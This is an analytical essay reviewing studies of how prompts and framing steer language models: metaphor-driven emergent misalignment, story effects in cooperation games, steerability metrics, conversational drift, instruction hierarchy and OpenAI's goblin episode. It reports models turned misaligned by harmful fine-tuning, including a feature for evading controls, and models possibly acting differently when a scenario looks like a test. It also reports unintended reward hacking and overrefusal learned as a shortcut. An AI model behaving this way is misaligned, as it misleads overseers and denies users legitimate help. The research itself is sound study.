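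A figure near the start of *Metaphors are a Source of Cross-Domain Misalignment of Large Reasoning Models* (Hu, Shu and colleagues, 2026) shows the beast metaphor leading a model toward jails and the virus metaphor leading it toward jobs and schools, with different internal activity in each case. The figure illustrates the idea but doesn't test prompting, since it gives no count of answers and no comparison with a neutral rewording. Nearly all of the paper's experiments change a model's training data.

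### Metaphors in training data

Hu and colleagues investigated why training a model on bad advice in one field makes it give bad advice in others, as when a model trained on insecure code then produced text about harming people. They hypothesize that metaphors spread the behavior from one field to another. For example, "bypass" describes going around a physical obstacle, but a writer can also use it for a medical safeguard or a security control.

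The first experiments used poetry, partly because earlier work had found that literary form can weaken a model's refusals. Two models continued pre-training on 42,700 ordinary poems and were then fine-tuned on harmful advice that looked innocent. Another language model graded their answers to questions from other fields on a five-level scale, with the top two levels counted as misaligned. For Qwen3-32B, which was fine-tuned on medical advice, poetry raised the share of misaligned answers from 24.5% to 53.8% on security questions and from 23.8% to 60.4% on legal ones. For the smaller DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, the share on security questions rose from 7.0% to 16.4%.

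Hu and colleagues describe the DeepSeek model's fine-tuning data as medical advice in the main text but as legal advice in two table captions. The captions are probably right, because the test was supposed to use fields the model hadn't trained on, and the results cover medical questions but not legal ones.

The larger weakness is that the comparison models had no extra pre-training. Pre-training on any long stretch of unrelated text, poetic or not, might make a model easier to corrupt afterward, and a control with plain prose would have tested this. Hu and colleagues did try poems with the metaphors blanked out, but only on the DeepSeek model. After that, 12.9% of its answers to security questions were misaligned, compared with 7.0% without poetry and 16.4% with intact poems. By that measure, metaphors account for a little over a third of the increase.

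The masking experiment has a better control. Hu and colleagues took 19,000 harmful medical answers, had a language model find 49,772 metaphors in them, and blanked them out. For comparison, they blanked out the same number of randomly chosen tokens in a second copy of the answers. They then trained a separate model on each version.

| Model and test questions | Misaligned answers, random words masked | Misaligned answers, metaphors masked |
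|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, security | 47.1% | 28.8% |
| Qwen3-32B, legal | 28.0% | 19.3% |
| Qwen3-32B, common misconceptions | 18.3% | 15.7% |
| DeepSeek 8B, security | 37.0% | 35.2% |
| DeepSeek 8B, legal | 47.0% | 44.2% |
| DeepSeek 8B, common misconceptions | 50.8% | 46.0% |

All six differences are in the direction the hypothesis predicts, but only two are large. The random-masking control matches the number of masked words but not their importance. Many random tokens are words like "the" and "of", while a metaphor is usually a meaningful word and may be part of what makes harmful advice harmful. Hu and colleagues also report 47.1% on security questions for a Qwen model trained equally long on the medical data, and they don't mention masking for it. If that is a separate model, random masking removed almost nothing that affected the result.

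The metaphor detector was also unreliable. On a standard test set, only 49% of the words it marked as metaphors were metaphors, and it found 45% of the metaphors in the set. A fairer control would mask literal nouns and verbs. Until someone runs that control, the 18-point gap is good evidence that the masked words helped the bad behavior spread, but weaker evidence that they did so because they were metaphors.

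Hu and colleagues studied Qwen3-32B's activations with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that splits them into many separate features that people can often label. They compared features before and after the harmful training. The features that grew included one for evading detection or controls. When the training data had no metaphors, features linked to bad advice across several fields grew less, while features linked only to medical advice changed more. Raising the evasion feature made the original model's answers worse, so it can contribute to misalignment. But they couldn't significantly improve the corrupted models by changing that feature, so it can't be the whole cause.

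They also used such features to predict, before the model answered, whether its answer would be misaligned. The predictions were right 75% of the time with ten features and 80% with fifty, compared with 50% for guessing. This shows that the features track misalignment, but it adds no evidence about whether metaphors cause misalignment.

In a small experiment, Hu and colleagues changed metaphors in a prompt. They gave a corrupted Qwen model examples of good medical advice before a question, which tends to improve its answers. In one example, they replaced "fitness is a journey, not a two-week sprint" with a contrast between a voyage across the Pacific and a harbor cruise, and the share of answers at the worst level of harm rose from 20% to 40%. In another, they replaced the body's "warning system" with a dashboard's check engine light, and that share fell from 40% to 20%.

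They interpret this as evidence that a metaphor can steer the model in either direction. But they don't report the number of questions, and all four percentages are consistent with just five questions and one answer changing each time. They also didn't test a neutral rewording. Given the evidence on how much rephrasing alone can change a model's output, this test is weak support for their interpretation.

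### Stories in a game about sharing

Stories have had a clearer test than metaphors, in a game that economists use to study cooperation. Großmann, Ivanova and colleagues (2025), in *The Power of Stories*, had copies of Llama 3.1 70B play it in groups of 4, 16 or 32. In each of five rounds, every player receives 10 tokens and decides how many to put into a common pool. The pool grows by half, and all players share it equally. A player's earnings for the round are:

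earnings = 10 − own contribution + 1.5 × (total contributions) ÷ (number of players)

In a group of four, each token a player contributes returns only 1.5 ÷ 4 = 0.375 tokens to that player, so a player always ends the round with more by keeping it. But if all four contribute everything, each finishes the round with 15 tokens instead of 10.

Before the game, most players received a story. Eight stories were about cooperation, including a folktale about the strength of a united family, another about pulling up a turnip in which everyone's effort counts, and summaries of the *Odyssey* and *The Three Musketeers*. The four control conditions were no story, an instruction to maximize one's own reward, and two nonsense stories, one about a carrot and one about a plumber. The table shows how much players in groups of four contributed, as a share of the tokens they could have contributed. In the middle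 column, one player always contributed nothing, and the share covers only the other three. The last column gives average earnings over the whole game when each player's condition was chosen at random.

| Condition | Same story for all | Same story, one free rider | Earnings in mixed groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximize own reward | 48% | 50% | 90.9 |
| No story | 55% | 49% | 73.8 |
| Nonsense: carrot | 66% | 60% | 70.7 |
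| Nonsense: plumber | 72% | 60% | 68.4 |
| *Odyssey* | 71% | 55% | 68.2 |
| Soup | 77% | 60% | 68.2 |
| Peacemaker | 84% | 58% | 66.3 |
| Musketeers | 85% | 58% | 65.5 |
| Teamwork | 91% | 55% | 67.1 |
| Spoons | 91% | 72% | 64.4 |
| Turnip | 95% | 66% | 65.2 |
| Old man and his sons | 96% | 61% | 63.6 |

When all players had the same cooperative story, they contributed much more than players without a story, and the pattern was much the same in larger groups. Under the earnings formula, four players with the old man's story would each finish with about 74 tokens, compared with about 64 for four players without a story. But in mixed groups, players with the old man's story earned the least.

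Großmann and colleagues present this reversal as evidence that stories help only when players share them, but most of it follows from the rules of the game. Since the other players' stories were random, everyone faced the same mix of partners on average, and whoever contributed more kept less. The reversal shows that cooperative stories still made players generous in groups with mixed stories, but not necessarily that a story's effect depends on the other players' stories.

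### Narrative or obedience

Großmann and colleagues introduced every story with the words "Your behavior is influenced by the following bedtime story" and told the player that its mother had read it the story every night. This wording is close to an instruction, so a player that shared its tokens after the turnip story might have followed the story's moral because of the introduction. In that case, a one-line order to cooperate could have worked as well or better. The experiment included a direct order to be selfish but none to cooperate, so it can't show whether the story had more effect than an order would have.

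The nonsense stories had no cooperative moral to obey, yet they raised contributions from 55% with no story to an average of 69%, which counts against a pure obedience explanation. The cooperative stories averaged 86%, so a little under half of their apparent effect also appeared with stories that weren't about cooperation. The mention of a mother and bedtime might have caused that shared increase, or merely the length of the prompt. The nonsense stories are the closest this study has to a paraphrase baseline. Comparing the cooperative stories with no story instead nearly doubles their measured effect, from 17 to 31 percentage points.

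When the group included a free rider, players given the teamwork story cut their contributions from 91% to 55%, below the level with either nonsense story, so they weren't following the moral blindly.

In a later paper with the same main title, Großmann and colleagues repeated the game with three overlapping pools and again found more cooperation when all players had the same cooperative story. They also mention a preliminary test that kept a story's words but removed its structure and context. The words still encouraged cooperation, though apparently less than the full story did. If that result holds, word association explains part of the effect and narrative adds to it. A better experiment would compare the full story, its scrambled words and a one-sentence version of its moral, each with and without the claim that it influences the player. All of these results come from a single model.

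The same considerations may explain why the hardship stories in Chun and Elkins's study had no effect. Written rules settled most of those cases, and the prompts didn't tell models to use the story. In the sharing game, by contrast, no rule determines how many tokens to contribute, and the prompt presents the story as a reason to behave in a certain way. FRAGILE's prompts didn't present their vivid narration this way, and it had no more effect than paraphrasing.

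### One dilemma in many settings

A prompt can also present the decision itself as a story. In *Framing the Game*, Robinson and Burden (2025) tested this with the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each gets 3 points, and if both defect, each gets 1. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets nothing. A player scores more by defecting whatever the other does, but both score more if both cooperate than if both defect.

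Robinson and Burden had Llama 3.3 70B turn this structure into stories without stating the points. The stories covered eight topics, from sports to fifth-century politics, and involved allies, enemies or neutral acquaintances in the real world or an imaginary one. Llama wrote 100 stories for each of the 48 combinations of topic, relationship and setting. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama then made the choice in each story twice, with the labels A and B swapped to cancel out any preference for a letter.

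The relationship between the characters had a large effect. GPT-4o cooperated with allies 72% of the time, with neutral parties 61% and with enemies 44%. Llama's figures were 54%, 49% and 40%. The models often recognized the dilemma in their written reasoning, but their choices varied as much from story to story when they named it as when they didn't.

Robinson and Burden treat this as variation in decisions about the same game, but the stories may have changed the game. In their example, the heads of the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank each choose between strict and flexible loans. Mutual cooperation brings moderate success in promoting economic stability, while defecting alone brings a short-term gain in influence. A director who cares more about economic stability than influence has no reason to prefer defecting alone, so for that character the situation isn't a Prisoner's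 Dilemma. The word "ally" also gives relevant information about how the other side will probably act. Much of the variation could therefore be a sensible response to different situations. FRAGILE's value-laden cases have the same problem.

### Scenarios taken for fiction or a test

Averaged over all the stories, the imaginary setting barely changed how often the models cooperated. GPT-4o cooperated 59% of the time in both worlds, Llama 47% in the real one and 48% in the imaginary one, and Claude 53% and 57%. But in stories about allies in fifth-century politics, GPT-4o cooperated 98% of the time in the real world and 37% in an imaginary one, and the other two models showed a similar drop. Since GPT-4o's overall rate stayed the same, it must have cooperated more in the imaginary versions of some other stories.

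The experiment didn't measure what the models took to be real, so it doesn't show that they act differently when they think nothing is at stake. A model made up all the stories, including those about actual people, and a reader could easily regard these as fiction too, just like the ones set in imaginary worlds. Moving a story to an imaginary world also meant writing new characters and a new plot. Since one model wrote the stories in batches, a plot pattern it repeated within a single combination could produce a change like the one from 98% to 37%.

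There is still reason to expect a language model to respond differently if it takes a scenario for fiction. If the network simulates characters, as the persona selection model proposes, an obviously fictional setup might lead it to do what a character in that genre would do. A scenario that looks like a test might instead lead it to give the answer testers usually want or the result textbooks report, as may have happened when gpt-oss-120B saw the name of the framing experiment.

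A researcher could sort a model's choices by whether its written reasoning treats the scenario as real. This would be informative but not conclusive, because an implausible detail might change the model's choice directly as well as making its reasoning treat the scenario as a test. A better experiment would keep the scenario's wording the same and vary only a separate statement that it is real, fictional or a test.

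### "Describe" and "what is happening"

A prompt can also request a narrative instead of supplying one. *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared two requests about the same 200 politically sensitive photographs. One was to describe the photograph's content. The other, which the paper calls the narrative prompt, was "What is happening in this image?" Nine models, seven of them from China, gave 10,800 answers to each request, half in Chinese and half in English.

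Yang and colleagues measured how often an answer advanced the Chinese government's official account. An answer would do this if, for example, it said the 1989 photograph of a man facing a line of tanks in Beijing showed a military parade. Two language models judged every answer.

| Answers that advanced the official account | "Describe", Claude Opus 4.7 | "What is happening", Claude Opus 4.7 | "Describe", GPT-5.5 | "What is happening", GPT-5.5 |
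|---|---|---|---|---|
| All models | 8.8% | 11.4% | 11.5% | 16.9% |
| Chinese models | 10.6% | 13.9% | 12.3% | 18.6% |
| Other models | 2.7% | 2.5% | 8.4% | 10.7% |
| Requests in Chinese | 13.2% | 16.6% | 15.3% | 22.6% |
| Requests in English | 4.4% | 6.2% | 7.6% | 11.1% |

These answers were more common after the narrative request, by 2.6 points in Opus's ratings and 5.4 in GPT-5.5's. The two judges' ratings differed on whether the two non-Chinese models changed at all. GPT-5.5's ratings showed an increase in all nine models, but Opus's showed one in only six, which could be chance. Longer answers can't explain the increase, because the narrative request produced slightly shorter ones.

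The result doesn't require any special effect of narrative. A model can describe a man, a road and some tanks without taking a position on the event, but it has to give some account of the event to explain what is happening, so the second request asks for different information. Each request also had only one wording in each language, so part of the difference may come from ordinary sensitivity to wording. The language of the request made a bigger difference than the choice between the two questions.

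The disagreement between the judges matters for any framing experiment that uses a model to score open-ended answers. On the same descriptions, GPT-5.5 flagged 2.7 points more than Opus did, a gap as large as the effect Opus measured. Three human experts checked a sample of 200 answers from the wider study, and each judge had missed more than half of the cases that most of the experts flagged. Comparing two requests under one judge removes some of this error, but only if the judge misses the same proportion of cases for both.

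## Tests of how well users can steer a model with prompts

The experiments so far mostly measured whether changing the wording changes the answer. Someone who relies on prompts to control a model also needs them to be able to produce the output she wants, and to change it by about the amount she expects without changing anything else. The prompts also have to keep working through a long conversation and when other instructions conflict with them.

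Prompts have several advantages as a control. Anyone who can write a sentence can use one, and it takes effect with the next reply. A user can read her instructions, and she can undo them by deleting them and starting a new chat. An employee who wants short answers in plain Spanish can ask for them without waiting for a company to decide that enough customers want the same. Miehling, Desmond and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Prompt Steerability of Large Language Models*, note that fine-tuning and activation steering generally influence a model more, but most users lack the computing power for fine-tuning and the access for activation steering. Apart from product settings, such as a choice of personalities, prompts are usually the only control a user has.

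### Reaching a chosen output

A user may fail to get the output she wants because the model can't produce it, or because she can't find a prompt that makes the model produce it. Vafa, Bentley and colleagues (2025), in *What's Producible May Not Be Reachable*, separate the two. If the user could give every output a score, then:

best possible score − score she gets = (best possible score − model's best score) + (model's best score − score she gets)

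The first bracket is the producibility gap and the second is the steerability gap. Suppose a perfect letter would score 10, the best letter the model could write would score 9, and the employee ends up with a 6. A more capable model could close only the one-point producibility gap, because the other three points depend on steering.

To measure the second gap alone, Vafa and colleagues used targets that the model had already produced, so it was certainly capable of producing them. They had five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, rewrite news headlines in a particular style. Then 62 people saw the original and rewritten headlines and had five tries at prompting the same model to produce the rewrite. Other people compared the results with the targets and said they would be very satisfied with only 17% of them. The last try was closer to the target than the first only about half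 the time, as would be expected by chance.

The 17% figure probably understates what users can achieve in ordinary work. The test barred people from using the target's words in their prompts, but users can normally ask for the specific words they want. Most people also want a good headline rather than one exact headline. The lack of improvement across tries is more worrying, because the word ban applied equally to the first and last tries.

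Miehling and colleagues tested reach differently, by measuring how far a prompt can move a model's character. They wrote system prompts that began "You abide by the following principles:" and continued with statements typical of a trait, such as enjoying arguments. They then asked the model whether it would say other statements about the same trait. Their steerability index for moving toward a trait is:

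index = [D(usual, maximum) − D(prompted, maximum)] ÷ D(minimum, maximum)

D is the distance between two distributions of behavior. The index uses D to compare the model's usual distribution, its distribution under the prompt, and the two extremes in which every answer shows the trait or none does. If each distribution were a single number from 0 to 1, the index would be how far the prompt moved that number in the intended direction. A model whose answers are agreeable 80% of the time, and 90% with the prompt, would score 0.1. A prompt for the opposite trait that lowered the share from 80% to 30% would score 0.5.

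Across 32 traits, a single statement moved Llama 3 8B an average of 0.22 toward a trait or 0.56 away from it, compared with 0.12 and 0.15 for IBM's Granite 13B. Adding statements usually increased the effect, but in some models it sometimes reduced it. Miehling and colleagues conclude that models are harder to steer in some directions than in others.

Some of this unevenness may only reflect where the models started. The agreeable model in the example could not score above 0.2 in the positive direction even if it followed the prompt perfectly, because the index divides by the full range rather than by the distance left to the maximum. Granite's low scores in both directions are better evidence of resistance, since a model can't start near both extremes of a trait. The test was also lenient, because the statements in the prompt closely resembled those in the questions. But all six models were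 small, and the larger ones were easier to steer, so current models may well resist less.

### Side effects of a request

A prompt can produce the change a user wants along with others she doesn't. In *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation*, Chang, Schnabel and colleagues (2025) measure this by treating a text as a point in a space with one dimension for each quality. They use reading difficulty, formality, variety of vocabulary and length, computing each with a fixed formula and scaling it from 0 to 1. Steerability depends on the distance between the point the user wanted and the point where the model's text falls.

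Suppose the bank employee has a letter that explains the conditions of a loan. She tells the model to make it easier to read but wants to keep its length, because every condition has to stay in. With invented numbers:

| | Reading difficulty | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Original letter | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| What she wants | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| What the model writes | 0.4 | 0.3 |

The steering error is the straight-line distance between the last two rows:

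√((0.3 − 0.4)² + (0.6 − 0.3)²) = √0.10 ≈ 0.32

Chang and colleagues divide this error into two parts. Miscalibration is the error along the direction she requested, as a share of the change she requested. She wanted difficulty to fall by 0.4 and it fell by 0.3, so miscalibration is 0.1 ÷ 0.4 = 0.25. Orthogonality measures side effects. It is the movement at right angles to her request, as a share of all the movement that took place:

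0.3 ÷ √(0.3² + 0.3²) ≈ 0.71

A value of 0 means no side effects, and 1 means the text changed only in ways she hadn't requested. At 0.71, the letter has changed as much in ways she didn't request as in the way she did. It is simpler, but some of the conditions may be missing.

In the main test, 2,048 requests each called for changes to three of the four qualities, with words such as "slightly" and "much" to indicate the amount. The best model, Llama 3.3 70B, had a median orthogonality of 0.72, almost the same as in the letter example. Its median steering error was 0.45, compared with 0.77 for choosing the qualities of the output at random. Larger models were better at changing a text by the right amount, but they caused nearly as many side effects as smaller ones.

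The figure for side effects is somewhat inflated because each request combined several changes. If a user asks for a text that is much simpler and slightly shorter, but gets one that is slightly simpler and much shorter, part of the error counts as a side effect even though she requested both changes. A smaller test avoided this problem by tracking only difficulty and formality and requesting a change in just one of them. In that test, Llama 3.1 8B had an average orthogonality of only 0.15, but its miscalibration was 0.99 and it often changed the text very little. In 13% of cases it returned the original text word for word, which can't cause side effects.

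When Chang and colleagues had Llama 3.3 70B make a text harder to read, it usually made the text more formal too. The median error was 0.40 when they requested harder and more formal text, and 0.54 when they requested changes in opposite directions, such as harder but less formal text. This would be expected under the inference account, because difficult writing is usually formal in training documents. Users therefore have less control when they want an unusual combination of qualities.

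Better prompts helped only with the size of the change. For Llama 3.1 8B, specific instructions that left out the usual warning not to change anything else lowered median miscalibration from 0.67 to 0.44. Prompts that kept the warning reduced side effects a little but left them large. Generating four versions and keeping the best lowered Llama's median error to 0.40, slightly better than GPT-4.1's with one version. The researchers picked the best version by computing its error, but a user would have to judge by eye. Further training reduced the error more than rewording did, though not the side effects.

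All these models are now old, and a formula for reading difficulty misses much of what a reader would notice. But people describe the same problem in everyday use. In interviews for *Conversations in Space* (2026), one person said that when asked to fix a single paragraph, the model "gives me a completely different version of the whole thing." Seven of the eight participants edited the model's text by hand instead of requesting a revision. One copied single paragraphs into new chats and then put the pieces back together.

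### Foreseeing what a rewording will do

A control is much less useful if its user can't predict its effect. Research on this usually starts from *Why Johnny Can't Prompt*, a 2023 study by Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues. According to *DimSteer* (2026), the study found that people without AI expertise relied on brittle strategies and folk theories about how the model behaved. *What's the Difference?* (2025), citing the same group's work, adds that people generalized from single examples and that changing a prompt could trigger unintended outputs.

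A year later, *Why and When LLM-Based Assistants Can Go Wrong* (2024) observed 16 people using a model to get help with software. Some didn't seem to realize that the text of the prompt affected the quality of the answer, and one thought the model worked like a search engine. Only two broke the task into steps and got the output they wanted. Participants had guidelines for writing prompts but considered them unnecessary because trying again was faster.

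When people retry a prompt, their best result can improve partly through luck rather than learning. Vafa and colleagues tested this in a larger experiment with images, in which people had five tries at reproducing a picture the model had made. On average, a person's best try was clearly closer to the target than their first. The researchers then had a language model rewrite each person's first prompt without seeing the target or any of the results. With five tries, these rewrites produced 52% of the improvement that people achieved, and with 20 tries they produced 87%. So about half of the apparent progress came from having several chances, and the rest suggests that people learned something from what they saw.

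Randomness in a model's replies makes it harder for users to learn from experience which prompts work. A user who adds "please" and happens to get a better reply may conclude that the word helps, and few people run both versions several times to check.

Even an expert might not find the best prompt by intuition. *Why is prompting hard?* (2025) studied small networks trained on simple sequences, for which researchers could calculate the best prompt exactly. Prompts that showed the network how an expert performs the task, a seemingly obvious strategy, gave worse results than the best prompts of the same length. The best prompts could match them at a quarter of the length. When the researchers tested each candidate prompt up to 100,000 times, they still identified the best one only about 80% of the time. These networks are far simpler than a chatbot, so the study shows that good prompts can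 be unintuitive but does not establish how often they are.

Newer models may require less prompting skill, because they can infer more from a vague request. *How To Do Things With Prompts* (Šekrst and Karlić, 2026) compared 1,000 prompts that people gave ChatGPT in 2023 with 1,000 from 2025. The share of prompts that left the requested action implicit rose by 14.9 percentage points. Šekrst and Karlić interpret this as a sign that users now count on the model to work out what they mean. Their data can't show whether the model worked it out correctly, and include only conversations that people chose to share.

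Records of real use suggest that the first prompt often isn't enough. In *MonitrLLM* (2026), 61.5% of conversations included at least one follow-up prompt. Users reported failure in 30% of those conversations, compared with 12% of conversations that ended after one exchange. People write follow-ups when the first answer is poor or the task is hard, so the difference doesn't show that follow-ups cause failure. Users reported no failure in the other 70%, so follow-ups may often have worked, but users can also miss a failure at the time. One conversation looked productive and the user rated it well, and the problem became clear only from a later note about the outcome.

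Knowing how an AI system works may help people catch its errors. *From Use to Oversight* (2026) studied 48 people who wrote cover letters with an AI writing assistant. Half had a "structural" idea of the assistant (how it works inside) and half had a "functional" one (what it is for and how to use it). Of the suggestions people accepted, 11% contained grammatical errors in the structural group and 22% in the functional group. The study measured how well people check an assistant's output, which is easier than predicting it.

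These studies give only indirect evidence about whether users can predict how changing a prompt will change the outputs. In a direct test, people would see two versions of a prompt, write down how they expected the outputs to differ, and then compare their predictions with the outputs from many runs of each version. To cover framing, the test should include changes that users don't regard as instructions, such as calling a loan a lifeline.

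### Lasting through a conversation

Most of the tests above used a single request and a single reply, but people often explain what they want bit by bit. Laban and Hayashi (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, measured how much this lowers performance. They divided complete requests into pieces. One request was a school math problem about how long a boy needs to make 60 snowballs if he makes 20 an hour and 2 melt every 15 minutes. In the divided version, the user first asks how long it will be before the boy is ready for the snowball fight, then reveals one fact per message.

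"LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation" reports more than 200,000 simulated conversations with 15 models on six kinds of task, including programming, math and summaries. Performance was on average 39% lower when a request was split across several messages than when it was given in one. Listing all the pieces in a single message preserved 95% of the original performance, so the rewording needed to split the request can't explain most of the drop. Splitting a request across just two messages was enough to lower performance. The two reasoning models, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, did no better than the others.

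The drop came mainly from inconsistency. Laban and Hayashi ran each conversation ten times and compared a good run (the 90th percentile of scores) with a bad one (the 10th percentile). The score on a good run fell by 16%, but the gap between good and bad runs more than doubled. Models often guessed at missing details, gave a full answer too early, and kept building on that answer after the user supplied facts that contradicted it. Making the models' word choice as predictable as possible greatly reduced the gap when the request came in one message, but not when it came in pieces.

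Repeating the information recovered part of the loss. The table gives average scores out of 100 on four of the tasks.

| How the user gave the request | GPT-4o mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| All at once | 86.8 | 93.0 |
| One piece per message | 50.4 | 59.1 |
| One piece per message, each repeating the earlier ones | 61.8 | 65.3 |
| One piece per message, with everything restated at the end | 66.5 | 76.6 |

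A final restatement recovered about half of the loss. It probably worked less well than a single complete message because the earlier wrong answers were still in the prompt. A user in this position would do better to put everything she has said into one message in a new chat.

The simulated user was another language model, which revealed facts but didn't correct mistakes. A real person could point out a wrong assumption and might recover more of the loss. But the simulated user always eventually supplied everything the model needed, and real people often don't. Laban and Hayashi think their figures probably understate the problem. In *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) attribute the drop to a gap between what users mean and what models infer, rather than to a lack of ability. The small loss on good runs supports this explanation.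 They also report a method that substantially reduces the drop.

A model can stop following an instruction that a user gives once and expects to last. In an example from *Role-aware Heuristic Episodic Attention for Conversational LLMs* (2026), the user told a model to begin every reply with the letter r. The model did so in its first reply but not in its fourth or tenth, although the instruction was still in the prompt, followed by thousands of tokens of text.

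Larger tests show the same tendency. According to *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026), Li and colleagues found in 2024 that models departed significantly from their instructions within eight rounds of conversation. They suggested that the model's attention to the system prompt weakens as other text accumulates. *SEQUOR* (2026) used 1,400 simulated conversations of 50 turns each, with requirements taken from real conversations. Models followed the requirements less accurately as the simulated conversations grew longer, whether the user kept the original requirements, added to them or replaced them.

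Personas fade in a similar way. In *Persistent Personas?* (2025), models assigned a character gradually returned to their default behavior, and their answers became safer as they did. This is a problem for users who want a lasting persona, but it also weakens harmful ones. Lu and colleagues found a seemingly contradictory result, that models drift away from their default in conversations about therapy and philosophy. Both results would follow if recent messages generally influence a model more than earlier ones.

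Lu and colleagues found little drift in coding, but their conversations had at most 15 turns. *ContextEcho* (2026) tested 23 models in much longer coding sessions and found that the models broke formatting rules and wrote longer replies. It is less clear how far this drift goes. *ContextEcho* cites a 2025 study by Dongre and colleagues in which drift leveled off within dialogues of eight to ten turns.

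Weakening attention can't be the whole explanation. *DIAL* (2026) presents a steering method that acts on every token the model writes, so it doesn't depend on the model attending to an old instruction. It still worked less well in turns 2 to 10 of a conversation than on the same requests asked alone, perhaps because its training used only single replies. The method preserved the requested quality better than a prompt did when the user gave the instruction once, but combining the two worked best when the user restated the instruction in every message. Ordinary users can't apply the steering method, so they can only restate the instruction, and they have to remember to do so.

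### When instructions conflict

A prompt usually contains instructions from several people, so a user's instruction may conflict with one the application's developer put in the system prompt. Companies intend the model to follow the system prompt when this happens. OpenAI's *The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024) proposed training models to do so, because they often gave the developer's instructions no more weight than text from users or third parties.

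Early tests found that models did not reliably prioritize system prompts over user prompts. In *Control Illusion*, Geng, Li and colleagues (2025) gave six models pairs of conflicting instructions, such as a system prompt that required at least ten sentences and a user request for fewer than five. The models followed such instructions 75% to 91% of the time when there was no conflict, but when there was one, they followed the system prompt only 10% to 46% of the time, depending on the model. They also strongly favored certain kinds of instruction, regardless of who gave them. *Who is In Charge?* (2025) notes that models responded more reliably to wording that suggested authority or expertise than to the official order of priority. If so, framing a message as authoritative could give it more influence than its place in that order would.

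Newer models do much better. *IH-Benchmark* (McCauley, Kan and Martin, 2026) tested 32 model configurations, which followed the system prompt in an average of 84.6% of conflicts with a user. GPT-5.4 did so 98.3% of the time and a large Qwen 3 model 60.4%. Without a conflict, the models succeeded 96.6% of the time, so a few of the failures probably weren't caused by the conflict. The two studies used different conflicts and scoring, so the difference between their figures doesn't measure progress exactly. But a model that follows the system prompt in 98% of conflicts gives an operator fairly dependable control.

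Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026) point out in *IH-Challenge* that a model may break the order of priority among instructions simply because it is bad at following instructions, which makes the cause of a failure hard to identify. A model trained to follow the order can also learn the shortcut of refusing too much, which would score well in many tests of conflicting instructions but would take control away from users with legitimate requests.

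When a model reliably puts the operator's instructions above the user's, the user has less control even if everything works as intended. If the bank's system prompt limits replies to 100 words, an employee who asks for a full explanation of a loan decision should get a short one. She could accept that if she knew about the limit, but operators often hide their instructions, and the model may not mention the conflict. In the basic version of the test by Geng and colleagues, the six models acknowledged the conflict in 0.1% to 20% of their replies. The employee may therefore blame her wording and rewrite her request several times, although the operator meant the limit to apply however she phrased it.

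## Cases from deployed systems

Since 2025, OpenAI and xAI have published explanations of several episodes in which their chatbots misbehaved in public and a system prompt was part of the cause, the fix or both. These episodes happened on a larger scale than any experiment, as ChatGPT alone had 500 million weekly users in the spring of 2025, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. But the evidence is otherwise weaker than an experiment's, because the accounts include no comparison group that kept the old prompt, several things often changed at once, and the companies chose which figures to publish.

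### Goblins in ChatGPT

ChatGPT users can choose a personality, a preset style of reply. Until March 2026, one option was "Nerdy", which worked through a system prompt. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) quotes parts of that prompt. The quoted parts told the model to be an "unapologetically nerdy, playful and wise AI mentor" and to use language playfully to undercut pretension, without mentioning goblins.

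OpenAI noticed the creatures after it launched GPT-5.1 in November 2025. Users were complaining that the model was overfamiliar, and a safety researcher who had seen a few goblins and gremlins asked colleagues to include them in a check of verbal habits. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch and use of "gremlin" by 52%, which didn't seem alarming at the time. With GPT-5.4 the creatures became more common still, and this time OpenAI looked at who was getting them. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin". Per response, mentions were therefore about 78 times as frequent with Nerdy as without it:

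(66.7 ÷ 2.5) ÷ (33.3 ÷ 97.5) ≈ 78

OpenAI suspected its training because the habit had grown from one model to the next, although the prompt alone might explain that gap, since goblins suit a playful mentor. The company had used reinforcement learning, or fine-tuning with rewards, to make its models follow the personality prompts, and a scoring system set the rewards. OpenAI compared answers to the same task with and without "goblin" or "gremlin". In 76.2% of the datasets it checked, the score meant to encourage the Nerdy style was higher on average for answers with those words, which nobody had intended.

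OpenAI applied that reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present. As training went on, however, mentions also rose in answers written without the prompt, and by nearly the same relative proportion. (The same proportion is a much smaller amount. With invented numbers, if 8% of Nerdy answers and 0.1% of the others mention a goblin, a threefold rise takes them to 24% and 0.3%.)

OpenAI attributes the habit to a feedback loop. The reward favored a playful style, some of the rewarded answers happened to contain a goblin, and the model then wrote more answers with goblins. Some of these answers became examples for later fine-tuning, which reinforced the habit. It is slightly surprising that the habit spread beyond the Nerdy prompt, because that prompt openly asked for playful language, and inoculation prompting suggests that such a request might have confined the habit to answers written under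 it. The habit may have spread because the prompt didn't specifically ask for creatures, or because the reused examples no longer included the prompt.

The claim that the Nerdy reward caused the rise elsewhere is the least supported part of the account. OpenAI didn't report a training run without that reward, and something else in the training could have made goblins more common both with and without the prompt. Still, its explanation is probably right, because the company found that the reward gave higher scores to outputs mentioning the creatures, in the setting where they were most concentrated.

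If so, a setting that a few users chose changed the model for everyone else, because OpenAI trained the model to follow the setting and that training changed the weights all users share. The effect varied by personality, though. In *OpenAI's Goblins*, haverin reports that between two model versions, mentions rose by 3,881% under the "Nerdy" personality and fell by 7% under the "Professional" one, whose formal style may have limited the habit.

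OpenAI retired the Nerdy setting in mid-March 2026, and mentions of creatures fell. It also removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data, but GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause. GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data contained many mentions of goblins and gremlins, along with raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. It also mentioned frogs, but most of those mentions were legitimate. GPT-5.5 never had a Nerdy setting, yet it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 did.

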